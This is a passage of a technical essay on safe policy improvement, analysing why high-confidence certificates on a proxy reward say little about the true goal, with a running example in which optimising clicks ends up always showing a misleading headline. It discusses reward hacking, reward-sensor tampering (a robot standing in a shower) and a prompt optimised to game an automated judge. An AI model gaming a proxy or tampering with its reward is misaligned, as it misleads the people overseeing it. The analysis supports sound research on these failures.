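### Testing on fresh data

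High-confidence policy improvement chooses its candidate $\hat\pi$ on one part of the data and tests it on another. When the test begins, the candidate is already a fixed policy, and the errors in the test data are independent of the errors that helped it win. With an unbiased estimator, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_{\text{test}}(\hat\pi, \tilde R)\,\big|\,\text{training data}\big] = J(\hat\pi, \tilde R).$$

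In the example, the winner's second estimate averages 0.50, no matter how high its first estimate was, and a valid 95% test passes the winner at most 5% of the time.

Splitting the data between the search and the test leaves less for each. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for this bias in randomised experiments, points out that splitting widens the confidence interval and may lead to a worse choice of winner. The effect on the choice can be large. Suppose one of the 100 policies really earns 0.60. An analyst using all the data would pick it about a third of the time. With only a fifth of the data for the search, the standard error rises to 0.11 and the chance of picking it falls to about 7%. The test still protects the user from bad candidates, but it cannot recover a good one that the search missed.

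When data are scarce, Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by searching only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. With an equal mixture, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time will be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead chooses policies by balancing expected value against the expected strength of the later statistical test.

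The protection also disappears if the analyst tests many candidates on the same data. Thomas and colleagues note that the error rate can reach $2\delta$ with just two candidates. If the analyst tests all 100 equal policies at the 5% level, about five pass by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.4% if the errors are independent.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 100 candidates and an overall rate of 5%, each policy has to beat the baseline by 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.6. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) develops a less demanding correction for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Policies with nearby cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so the errors in their estimates tend to be correlated, and a joint confidence bound can account for this.

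Cho and colleagues also estimate the difference from the baseline directly. Only people whose scores fall between the two cutoffs affect that difference. The test includes the uncertainty about the baseline's return, which a fixed performance floor leaves out. On synthetic data and data from a French job-counselling programme, their method found improvements more often than existing methods. Its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples, whereas the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues holds at any sample size.

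### Pessimism and copying

An analyst can also remove the bias without a test set, by computing a lower bound for every policy such that all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. The analyst can then use the same data to pick any policy, and its bound will still be valid, because the probability already covers every possible choice. For the 100 equal policies, the Bonferroni correction puts each bound 3.3 standard errors below the estimate. The typical winner's bound is then 0.625 − 0.165 = 0.46, which is below the baseline's 0.50, so the analyst keeps the baseline. Robust baseline regret uses the same logic, with a set of plausible models in place of a list of bounds.

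Copying the baseline works by excluding the options with the largest errors. Suppose ten of the 100 policies have a standard error of 0.20 because there is little data on them. The best-looking policy will nearly always be one of these ten, with an estimate of around 0.81. Excluding them lowers the highest estimate to about 0.62. The method of Laroche and colleagues applies this kind of exclusion to single actions in single states. Some bias remains among the actions with adequate data, and the tolerance in their theorem allows for it.

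### Policy learning with abstention

*Policy Learning with Abstention* combines copying with a held-out test. It covers one-off decisions about whether to treat a person. During learning, a policy may also abstain, which earns the average of the two possible outcomes plus a small bonus $p$. Suppose 60% of a certain kind of patient would recover with treatment and 50% without it, for an average of 55%. With a bonus of 5 points, abstaining is worth as much as treating, and it is worth more for patients with a smaller difference. The bonus favors abstaining where the choice matters little and is hard to settle from data.

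The algorithm uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies whose estimated values are close to it. It then changes each of these policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, and uses the other half of the data to choose among the changed policies. The baseline decides wherever the chosen policy abstains. The algorithm repeats this with several bonuses, tests the resulting policies on held-out data with a Bonferroni correction, and returns the first that passes.

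The main theorem is that the abstaining policy's shortfall from the best available policy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ observations, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. Ten times the data would cut the shortfall by a factor of about ten rather than three. But this calculation counts the bonus as part of the policy's value, although nobody receives it in practice. Without the bonus, the general rate is again $1/\sqrt n$.

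The practical evidence comes from experiments on synthetic data with 200 to 5,000 observations. They compared the abstention method with high-confidence policy improvement, using both the capped bound and the t-test, and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. With 500 observations or fewer, the simpler method did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements most often and gained the most. It returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs, as intended.

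The new test is better at finding improvements, but it does not strengthen the certificate, because it relies on a normal approximation that the capped bound does not need. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affected both who received treatment and how they fared, and that everyone had some chance of receiving either option. In the simulations, the recorded outcome was also the goal, so they could not reveal any harm from using a proxy.

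### Fixed errors survive the test

Held-out tests correct for choosing the luckiest of many scores, but they don't solve regressional Goodhart because they remove only the noise in the estimate, and the error in the proxy remains.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how a fixed error affects a held-out test. They surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two used a model's predictions to evaluate the new policy. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%.

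In their simplest example, the only choice is a dose. The outcome rises in a straight line until the dose reaches, say, 99% of the maximum, and then drops steeply to zero. A straight line fitted to the data is accurate for almost every dose. But because the line keeps rising, it leads us to choose the maximum dose, where it predicts a nearly perfect outcome and the real outcome is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because two large samples give the same line.

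In general, the bias in a model-based evaluation is the model's prediction error averaged over the new policy's decisions. The proxy's error has the same form, with $\tilde R - R$ in place of the prediction error. An analyst can use recorded outcomes to correct a bad model, as importance sampling does, but they can't correct a proxy's error because they contain it.

Let $G(\pi)$ be a policy's true return and $M(\pi) = G(\pi) + \xi(\pi)$ its proxy return. For each policy, the error $\xi(\pi)$ is the same in every dataset. Suppose again that 100 policies have a true return of 0.50, but this time the analyst has unlimited data, and the spread of 0.05 comes from these errors. The highest proxy return is about 0.625, as before, but now every fresh test set gives about the same value for that policy. The certificate of a gain in proxy return is correct, but the true gain is zero.

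### What a proxy advantage predicts in the normal case

The 100 policies are an extreme case because their true returns are all the same. When policies' true returns differ, a higher proxy return is some evidence of a higher true return. An error shared by all policies cancels in comparisons between them, so it does no harm.

Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 across the possible policies, and that the baseline and the new policy are both drawn at random from these policies. The earlier rule for equal variances, that the expected true value is half the proxy score, then also applies to differences between policies. The expected true advantage has the same sign as the proxy advantage but half its size, so if the proxy advantage is 2, the expected true advantage is 1.

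The true advantage has the same sign as the proxy advantage only on average. Given a proxy advantage of 2, the true advantage is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so there is a 16% chance that the new policy is worse than the baseline. With a proxy advantage of 1, the chance is 31%. These figures assume that the proxy returns are known exactly, so more data would not lower them. Even in this favourable case, then, a 95% guarantee of improvement on the proxy does not ensure a 95% chance of improvement on the goal. If the analyst already knows the baseline's true return, as in the earlier example, even the expected true advantage can have the opposite sign to the proxy advantage.

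Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For a jointly normal goal and error with covariance $c$, the predicted true gain per unit of proxy gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2c}.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps this ratio positive. Without that assumption, the ratio can be negative. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, and a proxy advantage of 2 predicts a true loss of 0.5. This can happen without any extreme values if the proxy overrates the worst policies most.

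For example, we can give equal weight to the three policies that each show only one of the three headlines. Their true returns are 0, 1 and −1, with a variance of 2/3, and their proxy errors are 0, 0 and 3, with a variance of 2. The covariance is −1, so the ratio is −0.5, and a higher click score predicts a lower value to the reader. With only three points, this ratio is the slope of the best-fitting line, not an exact prediction for each policy.

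### Heavier tails

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the assumption that goal and error are independent but vary how quickly large values become rare. They examine what happens to the goal as selection by proxy score narrows to a smaller and smaller top fraction of the options.

An error has a power-law tail if its density falls like $x^{-\beta}$ for large $x$. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law with $\beta > 3$, which gives it a finite variance. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal value of the selected options first rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without selection. The highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and since the errors are independent of the goal, the selected options are close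 to a random draw.

A trusted baseline is usually better than a random policy, so falling back to the average is usually harmful. If the baseline has a true return of 0.8, very strict selection on the proxy lowers the expected true return by 0.3, to 0.5, while the proxy return keeps rising.

The table below gives the results under different assumptions. The fourth row is from Majka and El-Mhamdi, and the others are from El-Mhamdi and Hoang.

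| True return | Proxy error | Expected true return as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | Power law, larger when the true return is low | Falls towards 0, the minimum |
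| Zero or negative, with no lower limit | Power law, with the thickest tail for the worst options | Falls without limit |

In the first row, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign", the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options fades to zero, but the goal keeps improving. A vanishing correlation among those options therefore does not prove harm.

Heavy tails are not always bad either. If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the highest proxy scores mostly reflect real success, and the correlation between proxy and goal among those scores approaches 1. If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation becomes negative, but sometimes only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, this began at about the top one in four million options.

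For a bounded goal with power-law error, selection can become unsafe much sooner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for the smallest share of options that is safe to select. That share is about half when the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, and 14% when it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The one-in-four-million case shows that this rule doesn't hold for every heavy-tailed error.

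In the last two rows of the table, the goal can fall below its average because the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example gives low-value options a greater chance of a huge error. With a scale of 1 and $\beta = 3$, keeping only options with proxy scores above 100 lowers the expected goal from 1 to about 0.0001. A thinner error tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so tail thickness alone does not determine how much harm selection does.

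El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case is harder to guard against. The error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the true return, and only the thickness of its tail varies between levels. An auditor who checked the average and variance at each level would find nothing wrong, yet strict enough selection makes the expected true return arbitrarily bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy scored each version of the system correctly except that it underestimated this habit-forming effect. Across 100,000 versions, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. They do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems. But its scores contained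 no sampling noise, so the same version would have passed a held-out test.

It is hard to tell which case applies to a real proxy. If a few policies or outcomes have enormous recorded scores, those scores could come from a heavy-tailed goal, where choosing the highest is right, or from a heavy-tailed error, where it is a mistake.

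## Why the guarantee stops at the specified reward

A certified improvement can do harm when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, but harm does not require any special kind of error. A certificate of improvement on the proxy, taken alone, is compatible with any effect on the true return, including a large loss, because the methods take the proxy reward as input and not the true reward.

### The argument

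*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) describes a safe policy improvement method as a function that takes a dataset and returns a policy. The dataset contains states, actions and recorded rewards, and the user also supplies the baseline and an error rate. The true reward is not an input, so if two worlds produce the same records, the method returns the same policy and certificate in both, even if their true rewards are opposites.

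The guarantee also stops at the recorded reward when that reward comes from a model of human judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained language models to be helpful while limiting harm. They trained a "cost model" on people's judgements of which of two responses was more harmful. The finished language model passes their algorithm's high-confidence test only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, according to the cost model, is below a limit.

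The guarantee covers the cost model's scores. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, no returned model failed, but the cost model defined failure. Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare responses from one of their models with those from an earlier method. GPT-4 rated the new model's response less harmful in 46 of 100 cases and more harmful in 29. This is some evidence, separate from the theorem, that the cost model tracks harm.

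The same records are also compatible with very different true rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a possibly distorted version of the true reward. For any true reward $R$ between 0 and 1, it constructs a second world where the true reward is $1-R$ and the distortion is changed so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true totals over $t$ steps add up to $t$, so a high total in one world means a low total in the other.

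Everitt and colleagues prove that if every distortion of the reward is possible, no agent can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst agent, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. Their example is a house robot that gets a very high reward reading in the shower. The robot cannot tell from its observations whether this reading or its reward for baking cakes is the false one.

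It remains to show that a bad true reward exists for every change of policy. Let $\mu_b$ be the baseline's occupancy measure and $\mu_\pi$ the new policy's. Define a reward that pays for whatever the baseline does more often and charges for whatever the new policy does more often:

$$R_{\text{bad}}(s,a) = \mu_b(s,a) - \mu_\pi(s,a).$$

Because return is the average of the reward weighted by the occupancy measure, the change in true return is

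$$J(\pi, R_{\text{bad}}) - J(\pi_b, R_{\text{bad}}) = -\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_b(s,a)\big)^2.$$

This is negative unless the two occupancy measures are identical. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) similarly uses a difference in visit counts to construct a reward that reverses a ranking.

Suppose the new policy on the news site always shows the informative headline. The construction gives rewards of 0.50 for Plain, −0.52 for Informative and 0.02 for Misleading. Under these rewards, the baseline's return is almost exactly 0 and the new policy's is −0.52. Readers who want short headlines and dislike detail might value the headlines roughly this way. That may be unlikely, but a log of clicks cannot rule it out.

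The certificate alone guarantees nothing about performance under the true reward. Only a policy with the same occupancy measure as the baseline is safe under every possible true reward, which in practice means keeping the baseline. Ozisik and Thomas note that an algorithm that always returns the baseline is "technically safe", though useless for finding improvements.

A similar result holds when the true reward is fixed before anyone collects data, as it is in practice, rather than chosen after seeing the new policy, as in the construction. Leaving aside ties, whenever the method changes the policy, the new policy is worse than the baseline under either a given reward $R$ or its opposite $-R$. If the method changes the policy for 60% of datasets, its error rates under $R$ and $-R$ add up to 60%, so at least one of them is 30% or more. To keep the error rate at or below 5% under every possible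 true reward, a method could change the baseline's behaviour for at most 10% of datasets, however many visits each one contained.

It can still be reasonable to treat a gain in clicks as evidence of a gain in value, but doing so relies on a belief the method has not tested about how clicks and value are related. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) makes such a belief explicit by assuming a known limit on how far each recorded reward can overstate the true one, and uses that limit to derive a lower bound on true value. The assumption also has to be strong enough. Everitt and colleagues show that agents that try to correct for distorted rewards may still have nearly the largest possible regret, even when only a limited number of states have false readings and high true rewards are easy to find.

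### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Perhaps a carefully designed proxy could avoid the problem by never ranking two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when this is possible. They call a proxy $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

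$$J(\pi, \tilde R) < J(\pi', \tilde R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, R) > J(\pi', R).$$

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return. This definition applies to any two policies, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues count a change as reward hacking only if the true return falls below the baseline's.

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if either is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable pairs when the set of policies contains an open set. An open set here is one in which every policy's action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

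The theorem applies to Markov decision processes with a finite set of states, all reachable, and a finite set of two or more actions. The reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Beyond reachability, the theorem requires no assumption about how the environment moves between states.

If two rewards point in different directions in the space of occupancy measures, then from any point in an open set, some small step raises one return and lowers the other without leaving the set.

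Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the set of all policies whose proxy return is within a fixed distance of the best contains an open set. The set of all nearly deterministic policies does too.

For example, suppose the news site replaces clicks with a better proxy that scores Informative 1 and the other two headlines 0. Among the three policies that always show the same headline, this proxy never reverses the true ranking, though it ties Plain with Misleading. But the site can also mix headlines. The baseline shows Informative 48% of the time, so its proxy score is 0.48, and its true return is 0.46. A policy that shows Informative half the time and Misleading half the time has a proxy score of 0.50 but a true return of 0. With enough data, a method could correctly certify that this policy improves on the baseline under the proxy.

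A method that fully maximised the better proxy would always show Informative, the best policy, so a hackable proxy does not always lead to harm, as Skalse and colleagues stress. They call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which optimisation is unlikely to find. The definition also ignores the size of a reversal. Still, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend validating any policy trained on one before deploying it.

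The problem is less severe when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

According to the original theorem, any reward on a finite set of policies has a non-trivial, non-equivalent and unhackable partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This excludes any set of just two policies, such as a baseline and a single candidate, because two points always lie on a line. If the proxy and the true reward both distinguish between those two policies, they are equivalent when they agree on which is better,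 and the proxy is hackable when they disagree. Even where an unhackable proxy exists, a designer cannot conclude from the theorem that a particular proxy is unhackable.

Errors in a model of the environment can also reverse rankings, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching theorem about them. But data can limit those reversals. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, total returns range from 0 to 10. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001, one policy's return cannot be more than 0.1 above another's in the model and more than 0.1 below it in the real environment. More observations of the environment reduce the error in the transition probabilities, but more observations of clicks do not reduce the gap between clicks and value.

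### The headlines under more data

In the headline example, more data can make the outcome much worse. Suppose the recorded click averages are accurate and the site uses SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, with a threshold of 50 observations. The baseline shows Misleading on 2% of visits, so whether SPIBB may change that share depends on the amount of data.

| | Times Misleading appears | Policy | Clicks | True value |
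|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 50% Plain, 48% Informative, 2% Misleading | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| SPIBB, 1,000 visits | about 20 | 98% Informative, 2% Misleading | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| SPIBB, 10,000 visits | about 200 | 100% Misleading | 2 | −1 |

With 1,000 visits, Misleading falls below the threshold. SPIBB keeps its 2% share and gives the remaining 98% to Informative, the better of the two well-observed headlines, which more than doubles the true value. With 10,000 visits, Misleading passes the threshold, so the constraint no longer applies and SPIBB gives all the probability to the headline with the most clicks. The larger dataset makes this instance of extremal Goodhart possible.

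The reversal occurs at any fixed threshold, not only 50, because the user sets the threshold and it does not grow with the dataset. A threshold of $N$ is reached after about $50N$ visits, which is 250 visits for a threshold of 5 and 5,000 for a threshold of 100.

Both certificates are correct about clicks, but at a threshold of 50 they guarantee almost nothing, because the theorem's tolerance is larger than any possible loss. A threshold of 3,000 gives meaningful guarantees. At a 5% error rate, with a log of 10,000 visits, the theorem certifies a gain of at least 0.02 clicks per visit for the mostly Informative policy, whose true value rises by 0.50. With a log of 200,000 visits, it certifies a larger gain, at least 1 click per visit, for the Misleading policy, whose true value falls by 1.46.

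A high-confidence test passes Misleading as well. To evaluate a policy that always shows it, importance sampling gives a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50 to each test visit where the baseline showed it, and zero to all others. The weighted click count is therefore 100 on 2% of visits and 0 on the rest, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 14. Under a normal approximation, the 95% lower bound averages

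$$2 - 1.645 \times \frac{14}{\sqrt n}$$

for $n$ test visits. It reaches the baseline's 0.52 at about 240 visits.

The normal approximation is rough because Misleading appears only about five times in 240 visits. The capped bound of Thomas and colleagues needs about 1,600 test visits. With 8,000 visits from a log of 10,000 set aside for testing, it averages about 1.47 clicks, almost three times the baseline's return. The test correctly shows that Misleading's clicks are not due to chance.

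Informative would pass the normal test after only about 13 visits. A method that looks for a candidate likely to pass would therefore tend to choose Informative with a small log, but would choose Misleading with a large one.

### Staying near the data

A defender of these methods could reply that SPIBB worked well on the small log because it keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, where the proxy is usually reliable.

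In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on fixed datasets. For many of the agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, policies trained on these wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

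Li and colleagues attribute this to cautious algorithms combined with helpful data. A cautious algorithm gives low values to actions that could lead outside the recorded situations, so it favors policies that can stay within them for a long time. In the hopping data, a recording ended when the robot fell, and the long recordings were those in which it hopped well, so staying within the data meant staying upright. They prove that a cautious algorithm will find a good policy with any of the wrong rewards considered, provided that every policy that stays within the data and does well on that reward is also nearly optimal for the true reward.

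This condition concerns how the data relate to the true goal, and a safe policy improvement certificate does not establish that it holds. It failed in some of the experiments. On a simulated running robot whose recordings all had the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that generated the data. Datasets from many different policies also gave less protection, because they offered more ways to stay within the data, some of them bad. Li and colleagues conclude that wider coverage can make a method more sensitive to a wrong reward, and warn that data can also be biased against what the user wants.

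The headline data lack this helpful bias. All three headlines are in the log, no visit ends early because a headline was bad, and a policy that always shows Misleading stays within the recorded situations. SPIBB held Misleading at 2% because it was rare in the small log, not because it was harmful. If the baseline had shown Misleading on 10% of visits, 1,000 visits would have been enough to lift the constraint. A limit on change that does not loosen as data accumulate can protect against the proxy's error, but only under a further assumption about that error's size or pattern.

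### Training that starts from the baseline

Another objection is that SPIBB computes the best allowed policy directly, whereas developers usually train language models by policy gradient, which adjusts an existing policy in small steps towards higher reward. An output that the starting policy almost never produces has little influence on those steps, so a wrong reward for it may do no harm.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a version of this. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of outputs $Z$, by at most $\Delta$. Let $\pi_0(Z)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces an output in $Z$. They compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward from the same starting point. If

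$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

then up to training time $T$ the two policies never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any group of outputs. $B$ is the largest length of the feature vectors that describe the outputs.

The proof covers a simplified setting with a single prompt, a policy whose scores are linear in the outputs' features, and training that follows exact gradients in continuous time. The allowed starting probability also shrinks exponentially with training time. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it is about two in a million at $T = 1$ and about one in ten billion at $T = 2$.

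Misleading starts at a probability of 2%, so the theorem's guarantee covers the news site only briefly. If the rewards are halved to fit the theorem's range and each headline has its own parameter, then $\Delta = 1.5$ and $B = 1$. The theorem then guarantees that the two policies stay within 5 percentage points of each other only until $T = 0.12$. In a numerical solution of the training equations, the policy first moves towards Informative, which starts out far more common, and stays near it for a long time. The probability of Misleading passes one half at around $T = 200$ and keeps rising. Stopping early would have given a good policy, but the click rate alone would not have indicated when to stop.

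Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors speed up learning. Training can stall on a mediocre output that is initially much more common than the best one, and wrongly giving the mediocre output a low reward steers the policy past it. But they list a high proxy reward for a bad output as harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking.

One set of experiments gives only weak support for discounting errors on rare outputs. The experiments trained four language models with 13 reward models and tested which measure of reward-model accuracy best predicted improvement on a separate "true" reward model. Giving less weight to rare outputs did not consistently improve the prediction. Ignoring errors on outputs that scored below the policy's current average usually did, but the correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4.

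### False records and altered measurements

Adversarial Goodhart can undermine a certificate before the method runs. Ozisik and Thomas analysed what happens if someone adds false records to the data used for a high-confidence safety test. They found that a single false record can destroy the guarantee for several existing methods, because importance sampling can give one record an enormous weight. An accidental error, such as a misread doctor's note, could have the same effect.

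A proposed test that is more robust limits the weights and stays valid if the user knows an upper bound on the number of false records, but it protects only the estimate of the proxy return.

A policy can also alter the measurement while it runs. In another version of the shower example, Everitt and colleagues describe a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking, in which the corrupted reading is the proxy and the uncorrupted reading is the true reward. If the baseline never entered the shower, the log contains no false readings, and the safe methods, which are cautious about unseen actions, will not favour going there. But a robot that cleans bathrooms will sometimes stand in the shower. Once the log contains enough of those moments, a method could certify a policy of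 standing there all day, and the certificate would be correct about the recorded reward. After deployment, the robot would collect more maximum readings, so each further round of testing would confirm the result more precisely.

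## Bounds from limited change in behaviour and limited error in the reward

Because the return is an average weighted by the occupancy measure, subtracting the baseline's true return from the new policy's gives an exact identity:

$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)=\big(J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)\big)+\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_b(s,a)\big)\big(R(s,a)-\tilde R(s,a)\big).$$

The true gain equals the proxy gain plus a correction. The correction is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the change in how often each pair occurs multiplied by the error in that pair's reward.

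If the news site switches from the baseline to always showing Misleading, that headline's share rises by 0.98, and its clicks exceed its true value by 3. The correction is 0.98 × (−3) = −2.94, which turns a proxy gain of 1.48 into a true loss of 1.46. When SPIBB held Misleading at 2% and gave the rest to Informative, the correction was zero because the only headline with an error kept its share. Clicks and true value both rose by 0.50. An error that is the same everywhere also adds nothing to the correction, because the changes in occupancy sum to zero.

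Safe policy improvement methods put a lower bound only on the proxy gain. Bounding the true gain also requires a limit on the change in behaviour, on the error in the reward, or on how much the two overlap.

### Limiting only the change

Suppose the new policy handles a randomly chosen fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes, meaning complete runs from start to finish, and the baseline handles the rest. The true gain of this mixture $\pi_\epsilon$ is $\epsilon$ times the gain from full deployment:

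$$J(\pi_\epsilon,R)-J(\pi_b,R)=\epsilon\,\big(J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)\big)\;\ge\;-\epsilon\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min}),$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest true returns that any policy could have. On the news site these are 1 and −1, so a trial on 5% of visits can lower the average true value by at most 0.10. If the trial policy always shows Misleading, the actual loss is 0.05 × 1.46 = 0.073.

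This cap holds for any bounded objective, even one that nobody has written down, and needs no assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward. To calculate it, though, the site has to know how bad the worst outcome could be. If a false headline could start a panic with a true value of −1,000, the cap at 5% would be about 50, which is too large to be very reassuring.

The cap also assumes that episodes do not affect one another. Readers who feel cheated may stop visiting, and then the visits handled by the baseline lose value too.

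The cap limits damage but doesn't certify an improvement. A policy that is harmful at 100% of visits is still harmful at 5%, and a good one delivers only a twentieth of its benefit. Showing Informative on only the trial visits would add 0.027 to the true value, instead of the 0.54 from showing it on every visit.

A policy can also change slightly in every episode rather than completely in a few. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, measures this kind of change on a scale from 0 to 1. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the fact that the average of any quantity can change by at most its range times this distance. Applied to the true reward, this limits how far the average can fall, however the policy changes.

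Developers of language models more often track the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old one's. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the loss in true reward to 10% of that reward's range, but at a KL divergence of 2 the limit is the entire range.

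It takes little optimisation to get that far. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Wahi cites a result that the KL divergence is then at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. This gives a cap of 56% of the range for four samples and no protection from 20 samples on.

The limit also has to apply to behaviour, not just to the size of an edit. Wahi describes developers who optimised a language model's instructions against an automated judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. A cap on the number of words edited in the instructions would not have limited how much the model's answers changed.

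A quantilizer also caps damage by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted policy's actions. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that tuning it can seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails.

### How the cap erodes

The 5% cap depends on choosing which policy to follow once per episode. If the system instead chooses at every step, with a 5% chance of following the new policy each time, the chance that it follows the baseline throughout a 50-step episode is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Suppose the baseline takes a robot safely across a narrow bridge in 50 steps, while the new policy always makes it step off the side. The robot will fall in about 92% of crossings if the system chooses at every step.

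The damage is smaller when reward builds up evenly over the episode, because the first deviation doesn't affect reward already earned. On average, the steps before it make up 35% of the 50 steps, so the damage is at most 65% of the range.

Mixing at every step is an old technique. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, in which each update blends a share $\alpha$ of another policy $\pi'$ into the current one:

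$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

They prove that a small enough share guarantees an improvement if $\pi'$ has a positive policy advantage $\mathbb A$. This is the average gain in return from letting $\pi'$ choose one action, in the states that the current policy visits, and then going back to the current policy. The benefit of mixing grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The possible harm from ending up in different states grows with $\alpha^2$, so it matters less for small updates. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, choosing

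$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb A}{4R_{\max}}\quad\text{guarantees a gain of at least}\quad\frac{\mathbb A^2}{8R_{\max}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and an advantage of 0.1, the share is 0.25% and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Both the advantage and the gain are measured in the reward the algorithm receives, which on the news site would be clicks.

Steps this small are useful only if the algorithm takes many of them, and repetition weakens the cap too. If each update replaces 5% of the current policy, less than half of the original baseline remains after 14 updates, and about 8% remains after 50. Suppose the replacement policy always shows Misleading. Every update raises clicks, and none lowers the true value by more than 0.073. But after 50 updates, clicks per visit have risen from 0.52 to 1.89, and the true value has fallen from 0.46 to −0.89.

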